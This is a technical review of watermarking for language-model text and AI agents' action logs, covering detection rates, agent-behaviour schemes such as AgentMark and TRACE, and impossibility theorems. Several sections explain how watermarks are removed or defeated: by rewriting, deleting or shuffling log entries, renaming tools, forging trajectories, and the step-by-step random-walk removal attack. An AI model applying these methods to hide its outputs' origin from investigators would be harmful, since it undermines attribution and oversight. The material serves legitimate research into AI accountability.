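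Their 2023 experiments with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, at a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, showed the same dependence on entropy. Aaronson's rule needed an average of 93 tokens to detect the watermark at a temperature of 1 and 890 at 0.3. At a temperature of 0, which leaves no choice of tokens, no distortion-free scheme could work. Huang and colleagues' scheme needed only 15 tokens at a temperature of 1, but its detector had access to the model. Later tests, including Lattimore's, have improved detection without that access.

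Pooling has practical problems that the formula leaves out. Ninety calls to the same bank share most of their text, and a careful detector counts repeated text only once. The investigator also needs to know that all ninety calls came from one agent. Even then, a positive result applies to the collection as a whole. If the purchasing manager had typed only the disputed payment by hand, the pooled score would hardly change.

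### Code and other constrained text

Researchers have mostly used code to test watermarks on low-entropy text, because they can run the watermarked code to check whether it still works. Language models' predictions usually have low entropy outside code too. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) found in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* that, in routine tasks, Llama and Mistral models gave one token a probability of at least one half in over 90 per cent of their predictions.

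They also calculated how this affects detectors that score each token yes or no, as a green list does. If the most likely token has probability p, the best such scheme can guarantee raising the average score by only about (1 − p)/2. At p = 0.5 the increase is 0.25, and a test needs about 64 tokens to reach four standard deviations. At p = 0.95 the increase is 0.025, and the test needs about 6,400 tokens. Their HeavyWater scheme does better by drawing scores from a distribution with a few very high values, so that an occasional free choice can provide strong evidence. It outperformed Aaronson's rule and the other distortion-free schemes in their comparison, which included coding tasks, but it still needs some free choices.

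Fernandez, Sander and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested watermarking on code that must keep working in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* They had Llama models rewrite 1,138 short Python programs while applying Aaronson's rule. The programs came from two standard collections, with average lengths of 180 and 80 tokens. They then ran each program's tests and applied a detector with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand.

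| Model | Temperature | Programs that passed their tests | Working programs that the detector caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1.0 | 92% | 3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 1.2 | 89% | 11% |
| 8 billion parameters | 1.4 | 71% | 29% |
| 70 billion parameters | 1.0 | 92% | 0% |
| 70 billion parameters | 1.4 | 90% | 0% |

The larger model's code was so predictable that the watermark was undetectable even at a high temperature. The smaller model's code varied more, but some of that variation consisted of mistakes. None of the watermarks the group compared had both a high pass rate and a high detection rate.

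In one of their examples, the watermark ends up partly in the variable names. The original function checks whether a number is prime, and the rewritten version does the same work but renames three variables. The new names helped raise the score to a level that unwatermarked code would reach about once in 300 tries, short of the one-in-a-thousand threshold. When a smaller model rewrote a passage of Dickens under the same rule, the score was one that chance would produce about once in 60,000 tries.

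Rewriting existing code leaves less freedom than writing new code, so these results may understate what a watermark could do in a program an agent writes from scratch. But the furniture firm's agent was editing an existing script, and may have changed only a few lines.

Other experiments found the same conflict between working code and a detectable watermark. *WaterMod* (2025) compared schemes on a set of Python problems. The scheme whose programs passed most often had a watermark so weak that the detector ranked a watermarked program above an unwatermarked one only 31 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. WaterMod's own scheme, which groups tokens by their rank in the model's predictions, reached about 83 per cent and had the second-highest pass rate.

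*Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) tries to limit the damage by following the programming language's grammar. At each step, its software identifies which tokens would keep the program valid and which of those only carry content. It then varies the watermark's strength, because tokens that determine the program's structure leave little freedom, while content such as names usually leaves more. This method uses the available freedom sensibly but can't add to it.

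*Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (Le, Ritter and Goyal, 2026) argues that schemes working token by token leave some of the model's freedom unused. A sentence may have several good translations, but once the model has written the first few words of one, the rest is nearly fixed. The paper's scheme, SeqMark, works on whole sentences. It samples many likely candidates, maps them by meaning, and spreads them evenly between marked and unmarked regions. It then generates sentences until one falls in a marked region.

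A green list caught 11 per cent of translated passages of eight to ten sentences at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with 92 per cent of open-ended news text. SeqMark caught every translation. On short programs, the green list cut the share of correct answers from 33.8 to 15 per cent, while SeqMark kept it at 33.6 per cent and caught 86 per cent of the watermarked programs. However, people wrote about a quarter of the programs that SeqMark flagged, which is far too many to support an accusation.

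SeqMark's detector also has to rerun the language model to reproduce the same candidates, which depend on the original prompt. For an agent, that prompt can include everything that happened earlier in the session, which an outside investigator is unlikely to have.

These tests all used fairly small models, and larger models tend to be more certain. Companies face the same constraint in their products. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's watermark is sparser in factual passages and hard to detect in small samples.

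### What remains after execution

The calculations so far assume that the investigator has the exact tokens the model wrote, which is unlikely for a payment. The software that reads the model's call usually discards the spacing and the order of the fields, and the tool's code then builds a request in the bank's format. The bank records who paid whom, how much and when.

All 51 forms of the call produce the same payment. An investigator who has only the bank's record sees an outcome that was certain whichever form the model chose, so the limit on power falls to α, the false-positive rate. When α is one in a thousand, the limit drops from 5.1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which is no better than flagging payments at random.

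The agent's other two actions leave more text behind. The supplier has the email, though it may be short, and the firm has the edited script, at least until someone changes it again. If the payment call included a free-text reference, a few words might also survive in the bank's records.

An and colleagues identify another weakness, which arises before execution. An agent uses many tokens to express one decision, such as which tool to call. A token watermark mostly affects how the agent words that decision and has little influence on the decision itself, which is the part an outsider is most likely to observe.

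A model's reasoning before it acts often has the most room for a watermark, since it can be much longer than the call, but few outsiders see it. In the survey that An and colleagues cite, *On Protecting Agentic Systems’ Intellectual Property via Watermarking*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 29 commercial agent platforms and frameworks by what they show by default.

| Visibility | Platforms | What users see |
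|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 (10.3%) | Complete reasoning and execution details, token by token |
| Partial | 24 (82.8%) | The sequence of actions and at most a summary of the reasoning |
| Minimal | 2 (6.9%) | Little more than the final output |

The widely quoted 82.8 per cent is the share of platforms in the middle group, which includes Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce. These platforms generally list the tools an agent used, partly because customers pay for them, but they hide the tokens. Including the two platforms that disclose least, 26 of 29 (about 90 per cent) hide tokens. Wang and colleagues argue that companies do this to stop rivals from training copies on their agents' reasoning.

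The survey is small, and it supports its authors' case for a different kind of watermark. It also reflects default settings, so a business that turned on fuller logging might see more. But it describes what a paying customer sees, and the timber supplier and the bank, which are not customers of the platform, would normally see less.

The model company may still have the original tokens in its logs and could run its detector on them, but it would hardly need to, because the logs already show that its model produced the call. A watermark could be more useful for checking a log that someone else keeps, such as the one on the furniture firm's server. If the firm claimed that the agent had written a particular call, the company could test the logged text with its key. But even with every token intact, the chance of detecting a watermark in the payment call would still be at most about 5 per cent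 at a false positive rate of one in a thousand, so a negative result would be almost no evidence about whether the entry was genuine.

Some researchers therefore put the watermark in the agent's choice of actions, which can remain visible after execution. But a test with a one-in-a-million false-positive rate also requires the equivalent of twenty yes-or-no choices that the agent could make either way.

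## Can the watermark be placed in the agent's choices instead?

A behavioural watermark uses a secret key to influence which action an agent takes next, without changing how that action is worded. A detector with the key then looks for a pattern across many decisions, such as the furniture firm's agent choosing to email the supplier, edit the script and pay.

### Tilting the odds

Huang and colleagues published the first such scheme, Agent Guide, in April 2025. They simulated social-media users who could like, bookmark, share, comment on, browse or download a post. In every round, a language model estimates how likely each behaviour is. Software then uses the key and the round number to pick at least three behaviours, multiplies their probabilities by at least 1.5, rescales all six so that they add up to 1, and draws one behaviour at random from the new probabilities. The model then fills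 in the details, such as the tag on a bookmark.

The detector counts how often the agent chose a favoured behaviour and converts the count into the same z-score that a green-list detector uses, with rounds in place of tokens. With three of the six behaviours favoured, an agent choosing at random would average 25 favoured choices in 50 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The watermarked agents scored from 4.0 to 4.8, or 39 to 42 favoured choices. Agents without the watermark scored between 0 and 1.4, below the detection threshold of 2. The comparison with chance is fair only if the favoured set changes unpredictably between rounds. If it stayed the same, an ordinary agent that tended to choose those behaviours could look watermarked.

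The test had only twelve runs of each kind, which could have produced no false alarms even if the true false-positive rate were about 20 per cent. The bias must have been well above the minimum, or have matched what the agents already preferred, because an agent with no preferences would make only about 30 favoured choices in 50 under the minimum bias. An and colleagues later ran Agent Guide on three sets of test tasks with three small models, and none of the nine scores reached 2.

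A strong bias also makes agents worse at their work. While developing their next scheme, AgentMark, Huang and colleagues measured the effect of a similar bias in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores such as heating a mug and putting it away. The success rate fell from 89.5 to 78.8 per cent, and successful runs took 26 steps on average instead of 20. On ToolBench, where agents answer shorter requests by calling web services, success fell by only 1.4 points. A slightly worse choice matters less there because fewer later choices depend on it. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same pattern with a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. Success fell by 8.1 points on the standard ALFWorld tasks and not at all on ToolBench.

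### Keeping the odds unchanged

AgentMark, which Huang and colleagues presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in July 2026, avoids this bias and also hides an identifier, such as a number for one customer's copy of the agent. It works with models that developers can reach only over the internet, because it doesn't change how the model samples tokens.

1. Software asks the model to state a probability for every available next action.
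2. It divides those probabilities into layers, each made up of equally likely actions.
3. It combines the key with the step number and the recent history to produce random-looking numbers, and uses one of them to select a layer.
4. It scrambles the identifier's bits with the key and lets the next ones select an action within that layer.
5. The model fills in the details of the action, and the software logs the action, the stated probabilities and the context.

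Suppose the purchasing agent has just read an invoice and can do three things. The model gives "check the order" a probability of 50 per cent, "email the supplier" 30 per cent and "pay" 20 per cent. All three actions have at least 20 percentage points, so the largest layer contains all of them and accounts for 3 × 20 = 60 per cent. Checking and emailing each have a further 10 points, which form a layer of two actions that accounts for 20 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent is a layer containing only checking.

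| Actions in the layer | Chance that the key selects it | Identifier bits it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Check | 20% | 0 |
| Check, email | 20% | 1 |
| Check, email, pay | 60% | 1 or 2 |

If the key selects the layer of three, the scheme gives one action the code 0 and the other two the codes 10 and 11. The key also decides which action gets which code. If emailing gets 0, paying gets 10 and checking gets 11, and the next two bits of the scrambled identifier are 1 and 0, the agent pays. The short code comes up half the time, but the key changes which action gets it, so over many steps each action in the layer comes up equally often. The agent therefore pays in a third of the 60 per cent, or 20 per cent of the time, which matches the model's stated probability. Checking the order appears in all three layers, so the agent does it 20 + 10 + 20 = 50 per cent of the time.

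Someone with the key can read the identifier by rebuilding the layers from the probabilities stated in this step's log entry. The key and the logged context reproduce the same random numbers, and so the same layer and codes. The agent chose to pay, which decodes to the bits 1 and 0. A step with these probabilities carries about 1.1 bits on average, out of 1.49 bits of entropy. If the model gave checking the order a probability of 98 per cent and each alternative 1 per cent, the average would drop below 0.05 bits.

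In tests with DeepSeek's chat model, the watermark barely changed how often agents succeeded. They completed 89.3 per cent of the standard ALFWorld tasks with it and 89.5 per cent without it. On ToolBench, the figures were 59.7 and 59.9 per cent. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the largest drop was 2.8 points, well within the variation between runs. A step carried about 1.2 bits in ALFWorld and 0.5 in ToolBench. The scheme can also run alongside a text watermark. When Huang and colleagues used AgentMark with SynthID-Text in 149 ToolBench runs, they recovered the identifier every time and detected the text watermark in 96.6 per cent of cases.

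### Whose odds are they?

AgentMark preserves the probabilities that the model writes out when software prompts it for them. An agent normally chooses a tool by generating the tokens of a call, without writing out any probabilities, so the written probabilities may not match how it would otherwise have behaved.

The evidence that the stated probabilities reflect how the agent would otherwise choose is indirect. Huang and colleagues point out that agents succeeded about as often with the keyed draw as when they received the same kind of prompt and chose for themselves, but two agents can succeed equally often while making different choices. Asking for probabilities also changed how the agent performed. On the standard ALFWorld tasks, agents that were not asked for them succeeded 83.1 per cent of the time, about six points less than agents that were. Listing the alternatives may have made the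 model think harder, but the probabilities then describe an agent that behaves differently from the ordinary one.

*Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (October 2026) tested the point more directly by comparing the odds the model stated when asked with the probabilities it assigned to each option. The entropy of individual steps under the two methods had a correlation of only 0.13, so the methods barely agreed on which steps offered a free choice. A company that runs its own model could read the odds from the model instead of asking for them, which the AgentMark group names as future work on open models.

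AgentMark picks actions at random according to the probabilities the agent reports, which changes the behavior of agents that would otherwise always take their most likely action. In the example above, such an agent would normally check the order every time, but under AgentMark it would, one time in five, pay without checking the order or sending an email. AgentMark doesn't bias the choice away from the reported probabilities, but for payments a developer might reasonably want the cautious option every time.

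The schemes that act at the moment of decision also need a list of options to choose from. Household commands and web services come with such a list, but a coding agent may call the same "run a command" tool a hundred times, making its real choices only in the text of each command. A developer could ask the model to propose several commands and use the key to choose among them, but the tests so far have used ready-made lists.

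Whoever controls the software around the model controls the draw. The furniture firm's agent runs on the firm's own server, where a technician could replace the keyed draw with an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the developer runs the agent itself, so that every trajectory carries the watermark before anyone else handles it. Neither arrangement helps against a fraudster who builds an agent from scratch and has no reason to add a watermark. Agent Guide therefore applies to the fake celebrity account that motivated it only if the fraudster rents the agent from a company that watermarks its products.

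### Logs with missing steps

Logs lose entries when software crashes, a platform filters them, or someone deletes them. Agent Guide handles missing entries poorly because it ties the favoured set to the round number. Once an entry disappears, the detector compares every later action with the wrong set. An and colleagues calculated that if a 50-step log loses five random entries, the detector compares only the first seven or eight actions, on average, with the right set.

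AgentMark spreads its identifier over the whole log. Each bit it embeds is an equation that records whether some of the identifier's bits, such as the first, third and fourth, contain an odd or even number of ones. The key determines which bits go into each equation. The detector solves the equations from the surviving steps together, so any steps will do if enough survive. An eight-bit identifier needs eight independent equations, and each equation beyond the eighth roughly halves the chance that the detector can't find a unique answer.

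Spare equations also reduce false positives, because the equations from an unwatermarked log usually contradict one another. Huang and colleagues simulated this for a 128-bit identifier. The share of unwatermarked logs that passed the check was 60.6 per cent with no spare equations, 7 per cent with four and 0.4 per cent with eight. Each spare equation roughly halves the rate, so reaching one in a million would take about twenty. A zero-bit watermark needs the same number of free yes-or-no choices.

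SeqWM, by An and colleagues, places the watermark in the transitions between actions. The key and the last three actions determine eight favoured sets, each with two or three options. The more sets an option belongs to, the more the software raises its odds, by a factor of up to about seven. The detector checks each action in the log against the three before it, so one missing entry can spoil at most four checks. It then repeats the calculation with 1,000 wrong keys and reports how many scored as well as the right one. Because it tests every key on the same log, an agent's habits can't produce a false positive on their own.

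SeqWM passed its detection test in all nine combinations of three benchmarks and three small models, with scores from 2.5 to 11.4. The lowest score came from a simulated social network with only 100 steps. When the researchers deleted a small share of the actions, detection stayed nearly perfect, and it declined gradually as they deleted up to half.

The watermark's effect on the agent's usefulness is harder to establish. An and colleagues conclude that the scheme preserves usefulness, but their experiments measured detection and robustness, not task success. One of their settings looks harmful. Before applying the bias, the software raises every option below 20 per cent to 20 per cent. If the purchasing agent is 98 per cent sure it should check the order and gives 1 per cent to each of two alternatives, this floor alone would raise the chance of doing something else from 2 to 29 per cent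 after rescaling. The floor creates free choices where the agent had almost none, which may be one reason the watermark is so easy to detect.

A longer history makes the watermark easier to detect in complete logs but harder to detect when steps are missing. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, which uses the same kind of detector, compared histories of one and three actions. The longer history raised detection on complete logs from 83 to 98 per cent, but when 30 per cent of the steps were lost, it lowered detection from 48 to 24 per cent. Shuffling the steps removed the watermark almost entirely with either history, because the watermark depends on the order of the actions. Software that sorted entries by tool instead of by time, or mixed the steps of several agents working in parallel, would probably do similar damage by accident.

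### Logs that someone has rewritten

A log's format or wording can change even when every step is kept. An update may reformat it, or a company may rename the tools to match its own product. Such changes are a serious problem for AgentMark because its random numbers depend on the recorded context. Huang and colleagues had a model reword the observations in ALFWorld logs without altering any facts. The agent's choice then matched the original at 49 per cent of the steps, and the detector recovered the right bits at only 17 per cent. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* points out that even this result overstates how well the watermark survives rewording. The published test code kept the random numbers fixed while the wording changed, so the test measured only the effect of the shift in the model's stated probabilities. In real use the random numbers would change as well.

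Gao and colleagues designed TRACE for the hardest case, in which the person who wants to hide the agent's origin also keeps the log. For example, a reseller might license a developer's agent and sell it under its own name, or advertise an expensive agent and run a cheaper one. The reseller stores the agent's trajectories for billing and can edit them before anyone else sees them. Deleting entries disrupts any watermark that relies on position in the log, and rewriting entries disrupts any that relies on content, so TRACE uses one of each.

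The content-based selection channel applies Aaronson's rule to actions. The random numbers come from the key and the actions recorded at the previous step, and the agent's stated odds don't change. Decisions with the invoice example's odds of 50, 30 and 20 per cent would average about 1.78 on Aaronson's test, compared with 1 in an ordinary log. After about 26 such decisions, the expected total would be four standard deviations above chance.

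The tally channel uses the position of log entries, not their content. After each decision, the log normally has one entry for the tool's result. At positions that the key selects, the software adds a second entry that repeats information the agent already has. The number of entries after a decision matches the key's pattern about half the time in an unwatermarked log and every time in a watermarked one, provided that the log's format allows the extra entries. Thirty matches in a row would happen by chance about once in a billion tries.

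The ToolBench results show how the two channels cover for each other. The figures are detection scores, with 2 as the threshold.

| Watermark | Log untouched | 70% of tool results deleted | After the heaviest rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased choices | 7.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| AgentMark | 15.9 | 8.7 | −4.0 |
| TRACE, selection channel | 11.3 | 4.1 | −3.5 |
| TRACE, tally channel | 14.3 | below 2 | 14.3 |

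Both of TRACE's channels failed only when the researchers combined heavy deletion with heavy rewriting, in most cases 70 per cent deletion with at least 60 per cent rewriting. The agents succeeded about as often with the watermark as without it: 83.6 per cent against 82.4 on the standard ALFWorld tasks, and 76.6 against 77.2 on ToolBench. The tally channel added eleven or twelve entries to the log of each ALFWorld task, though these entries ran no tools.

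The guarantees hold only for the edits that Gao and colleagues allow. An editor may delete tool results but not the agent's decisions, because they assume that a missing decision would show up in a comparison with the record of what the agent executed. A developer with such a record could often settle the dispute without a watermark, by comparing the record with the reseller's log. The detector must also know which options the agent had at each step, from a source that the reseller can't edit. If the reseller runs a different model, the missing watermark suggests that something is wrong but doesn't identify the substitute.

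*Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* focuses on renamed tools. It uses a sentence encoder, a model that places texts with similar meanings close together, to sort the 2,128 tools in its ToolBench tests into 100 groups. The watermark applies to these groups. The key determines whether a step from one group to the next counts as green, and 95 per cent of the time the software picks from the green options if there are any. A renamed email tool should stay in the same group, so the detector still recognises the step.

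The table compares this with a version that uses exact tool names. The ranges cover five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each test pooled twenty runs and allowed a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Change to the log | Detected, using exact names | Detected, using groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 71–84% |
| Tools renamed | 5–17% | 49–66% |
| 30% of steps deleted | 81–93% | 45–59% |
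| Both | 3–8% | 21–34% |

On ALFWorld the advantage after renaming was even greater, at 92 to 97 per cent against 1 per cent or less. But the grouping gives up about half of each step's capacity, and the watermarked agents made the same choice as unwatermarked ones on only 72 to 83 per cent of the ToolBench steps. Nobody knows how much the different choices matter, because the agents chose tools without running them.

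A further comparison suggests that the grouping watermark may not be the most useful part of the new scheme. On the same logs, AgentMark with a 16-bit identifier succeeded 97 per cent of the time, but only 63 per cent after tools were renamed. When AgentMark could use the sentence encoder to match renamed tools with the originals, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for the new scheme. A detector that can recognise renamed tools may therefore be enough, at least when the logs still contain the stated odds that AgentMark needs.

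The same work also examined forgery, which earlier research on agent watermarks had not covered. Without a secret grouping, forged trajectories passed every time. The keyed version cut the pass rate to about 1 per cent in its best setting, but forgeries that copied the owner's real behaviour still passed 76 to 98 per cent of the time.

### How many decisions, and on what tasks?

The amount of evidence in a single run depends on the task. Gao and colleagues counted about 1.4 usable decisions per ToolBench task, and none of the schemes they tested could identify an agent from one such run. With ten runs pooled, TRACE's tally channel detected the watermark every time at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. ALFWorld runs last 23 to 25 steps, and a single run was enough for detection in 85 to 94 per cent of cases. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent would still be far too high for screening accounts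 in bulk.

AgentMark needs roughly 148 bits to recover a 128-bit identifier with a false-positive rate of one in a million. At the capacities its developers measured with DeepSeek's model, that takes about 30 ToolBench tasks or six ALFWorld tasks. An eight-bit identifier would need 28 bits, or about six ToolBench tasks, but could distinguish only 256 agents. For groups of similar tools, *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* puts the minimum for a 128-bit identifier at 422 steps.

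The number of bits embedded also depends on the model. On ToolBench, AgentMark embedded 4.9 bits per task with DeepSeek's model and 2.1 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which finished in fewer than three steps compared with DeepSeek's seven. But on the standard ALFWorld tasks, it embedded about three times as many bits with Gemini as with DeepSeek. A more capable agent might leave less evidence because it finishes sooner, or more because it takes on longer jobs.

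None of these settings closely resembles the furniture firm's office. ALFWorld suits watermarks because an agent looking for a mug can open the cupboards in almost any order. Agent Guide and part of the AgentMark tests used simulated social networks. ToolBench tasks are closer to office work, but their runs are short. Paying the month's timber invoices could involve dozens of calls, but most would follow a fixed routine, and an accountant would worry if the agent varied that routine to carry a watermark. Long coding sessions look more promising because they involve hundreds of calls and allow many reasonable orders for reading files and running tests.

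### Owners and victims

Several behavioural watermarks are meant to protect a company's investment. Wang and colleagues designed AGENTWM to catch rivals who train a copy on an agent's outputs. In their demonstration, such a copy reached 95 per cent of the original's pass rate. AGENTWM relies on actions that do the same job, such as sending an email through Outlook or Gmail, or moving a file in one call instead of copying it and deleting the original. It changes how often each version appears in the action log a customer sees. Each customer gets a different selection from 101 such swaps, so a model trained on one customer's logs picks up that customer's pattern.

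To test a suspect model, the developer sends it queries and measures how often the model uses each version. In the experiments, the test distinguished copies from other models without error and, with suitable settings, identified the right customer 92 to 100 per cent of the time. The swaps reduced trajectory quality by at most 3 per cent. Attackers who knew all five kinds of swap could not remove the watermark without losing about 36 per cent of trajectory quality.

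AGENTWM makes its swaps after the agent has finished, just before the customer receives the list. A customer's record may therefore show an email through Outlook that the agent sent through Gmail. This does no harm when the aim is to catch a copycat, but in a dispute over a payment, the provider would have deliberately put false entries in the evidence.

ActHook, the scheme in *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), protects datasets for training agents. It inserts extra actions that don't affect the outcome of a task, and links them to a secret phrase. An agent trained on the data performs these actions much more often when the phrase appears in its input. In tests on mathematical reasoning, web search and software engineering, detection scored an average of 94.3, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. MemMark, which *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* lists among related work, puts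 its watermark in what an agent writes to its long-term memory, so that the owner can attribute the stored record.

| Scheme | What it is for | What the detector needs, besides the key |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Guide | Identifying malicious agents, protecting a company's agent | The numbered sequence of behaviours |
| AgentMark | Audits and regulation, protecting a company's agent | Actions, stated odds and the exact context of each step |
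| SeqWM | Showing which agent produced a sequence | Actions in order, and the options at each step |
| TRACE | Showing that a reseller is selling the developer's agent | The log, and the options at each step |
| *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* | Proving ownership of trajectories | Actions in order, with names or descriptions |
| AGENTWM | Catching copies of a trained agent | Answers from the suspect model |
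| ActHook | Catching unlicensed use of training data | Answers from the suspect model |

Neither the timber supplier nor the bank could use any of these methods without help, because the sequence of actions is on the firm's server and whoever built the agent has the key. A social-media company is better placed, since it sees everything an account posts, likes and shares, and could send that history to a developer for testing. It would not see the options the agent passed over, which SeqWM and TRACE need, but it could guess them on a platform with a fixed set of buttons.

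AgentMark could help the investigator identify which deployment acted. The model company's records stop at the reseller's account, but if the reseller gave each customer's agent its own identifier, the log would point to the furniture firm. However, only the firm holds that log in enough detail for AgentMark. If the firm hands it over willingly, everyone already knows whose agent it was. The identifier would be useful mainly if the log surfaced somewhere else, or if the firm claimed that the log belonged to another customer.

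Resistance to deletion helps a developer prove that a log came from its agent, but it can work against someone the agent has harmed. If the firm deletes the manager's approval of the new bank details, a detector will still find the watermark in the remaining actions and confirm that the agent produced them. TRACE might expose heavy editing. Rewriting lowers its selection score but not its tally, while deletion lowers the tally more than the selection score, so a large gap between the two would be suspicious. But deleting one entry among dozens would hardly change either score.

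## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

Each watermark described so far survives some changes and not others. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that no watermark can survive every change, provided two assumptions hold. Most of the later debate is about those assumptions.

### Strong and weak watermarks

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes, such as replacing up to 5 per cent of the words. Their theorem rules out strong watermarks but doesn't apply to weak ones.

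A quality function makes "worse" precise by giving every response a score between 0 and 1 for how well it answers the prompt. Removal succeeds if the new response scores at least as high as the original and the detector doesn't flag it. The new response can differ in meaning from the original. If the prompt asks for an essay, any other essay that would earn the same grade is good enough. The purchasing agent's email has to ask the timber supplier to confirm the right amount, because the task requires it, but the greeting, tone and sentence order can change.

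This definition is looser than paraphrasing because a paraphrase can preserve part of a watermark. For example, if a model used the key to choose the characters' names in a story, a rewrite that kept every name would keep that part of the watermark.

The theorem assumes that the attacker has two abilities.

- **Judging quality.** The attacker can score any response to the prompt, at least up to the quality that the watermarked model produces.
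- **Making small changes.** The attacker can alter a response at random, and each alteration has at least some fixed chance, ε (epsilon), of leaving it as good as before. The chance can be low.

The small changes must also satisfy a mixing condition. The responses that are at least as good as the original form a network, with a line from one response to another if one small change can turn the first into the second. It must be possible to get from any response to any other along these lines, and a random path must not be forced into a fixed cycle. Such a path gradually loses its connection with its starting point, as a pack of cards loses its original order with enough shuffling. The number of steps this takes is the mixing time, t.

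Let α be the scheme's false-positive rate on any fixed output, as in the limit on detection. According to the theorem, some attacker who has only the prompt and one watermarked response can remove the watermark with probability about (1 − α)/2, using a number of small changes proportional to t/ε.

### Why a secret key doesn't help

The proof follows a random path across the map.

1. The attacker starts from the watermarked response and makes small changes at random, discarding any that lower the quality. Every response on the path is therefore at least as good as the first.
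2. After enough steps, the mixing condition makes the end of the path almost independent of its start.
3. Neither the small changes nor the quality score depends on the key, so the end of the path is almost independent of the key too.
4. The detector flags any fixed response under at most a share α of the keys, so it flags the final response with a probability of at most about α.

Suppose there are a million acceptable emails to the supplier and the false-positive rate is one in a thousand. Each email carries the watermark under at most one key in a thousand, so on average a key marks at most a thousand of the million. The agent's email is one of those thousand. If the path ends at a random acceptable email, the chance that it is also watermarked is at most one in a thousand.

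The attacker doesn't need to know the key or which scheme the company uses. A longer key or a better-hidden watermark wouldn't help, so the theorem also covers undetectable schemes. Zhang and colleagues deliberately favored the defender by letting the scheme use the model's internal workings and letting the detector see the prompt, and the proof still holds. A scheme can escape step 4 only by flagging a large share of all good responses, whoever wrote them, which would make it useless as evidence.

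The basic version has a factor of one half because it assumes good mixing only among responses of at least median quality. A longer version gives the success rate as a product of several terms. Given enough steps, the attacker succeeds about 94 per cent of the time if the assumptions cover all but the worst 5 per cent of watermarked responses, the false-positive rate is one in a thousand, and the path's end is within 1 per cent of complete independence.

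The theorem gives the number of steps needed only in terms of the mixing time, which nobody has calculated for emails, essays or programs.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on 200-token news passages from Llama 2, using three watermarks. The average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for a green-list scheme, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a variant that keeps one green list throughout, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a distortion-free scheme. For comparison, about one unwatermarked text in twenty would score above 1.645. GPT-4 compared the altered texts with the originals on a scale from −1 (strongly prefers the original) to +1 (strongly prefers the altered version), and the averages were between −0.07 and −0.09. Two image watermarks also became undetectable at the one-in-twenty level, though image quality fell slightly more.

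These results are weaker than they look. The quality averages include only texts whose watermark the attack removed. The researchers also ran the detector on each intermediate text and stopped once the score fell below the threshold, whereas an attacker without the detector would have to guess when to stop.

### A different theorem, about text without a watermark

Another result from 2023 often gets mixed up with this one. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, asked how well any detector could tell AI text from human text. Their bound uses the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. They measure a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random AI text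 a higher score than a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5. The bound is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

When the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of AI and human text is 0.2, no detector can achieve an AUROC above 0.68. Catching 90 per cent of AI text while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of human text requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The pessimistic conclusion also depends on the premise that better models write more like people and so lower the TV. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this premise with a toy language and with four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, after collapsing its vocabulary into five groups of tokens. The premise is plausible, but this evidence for it is thin.

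A watermark changes the calculation by creating a difference between the model's choices and people's. A one-in-a-million test requires twenty free yes-or-no choices. Suppose people and the model both make them at random. Without a key, the TV is 0 and no detector can beat guessing. If a key fixes all twenty of the model's choices, a person will almost never match the pattern, so the TV and the bound are both almost 1. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be close to 1 for a watermarked model.

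So Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem limits detectors that must infer authorship from the writing, while Zhang and colleagues' theorem concerns someone who removes a pattern that a company put there. The two have understandably been confused. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey of detection methods, lists the Sadasivan bound under "impossibility". Sadasivan and colleagues also report experiments in which paraphrasing defeated a watermark, and they use the bound to explain the results, since paraphrasing can make watermarked text more like human text again.

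*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replies directly to the bound. It proves that if the two sources differ at all, a detector can become as accurate as desired by examining enough samples, because the distance between collections of texts from the two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. Like pooling payment calls, this requires many samples, and the timber supplier has only one email.

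### Watermarks that provably survive editing

Several proofs seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues by showing that certain watermarks survive changes to a fixed percentage of the text, however long it is. Christ and Gunn proved that their pseudorandom codes give a watermark that survives random substitutions at any rate below one half and random deletions at any rate below one, if the text is long enough. For deletions, they had to assume that the model's choices behave like independent noise. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, object that this assumption conflicts with decades of linguistics, since earlier words strongly influence later ones.

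Golowich and Moitra's own scheme is undetectable and survives insertions, deletions and substitutions affecting a constant share of the text, even when an adversary chooses where to make them. Each symbol in their code points to a position in a hidden codeword instead of standing for its next bit, so a missing or extra word doesn't misalign everything after it. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), the paper on Kuditipudi and colleagues' fixed list of random numbers, had already proved robustness to insertions and deletions, but Golowich and Moitra calculate that the share of edits its proof covers shrinks as texts get longer.

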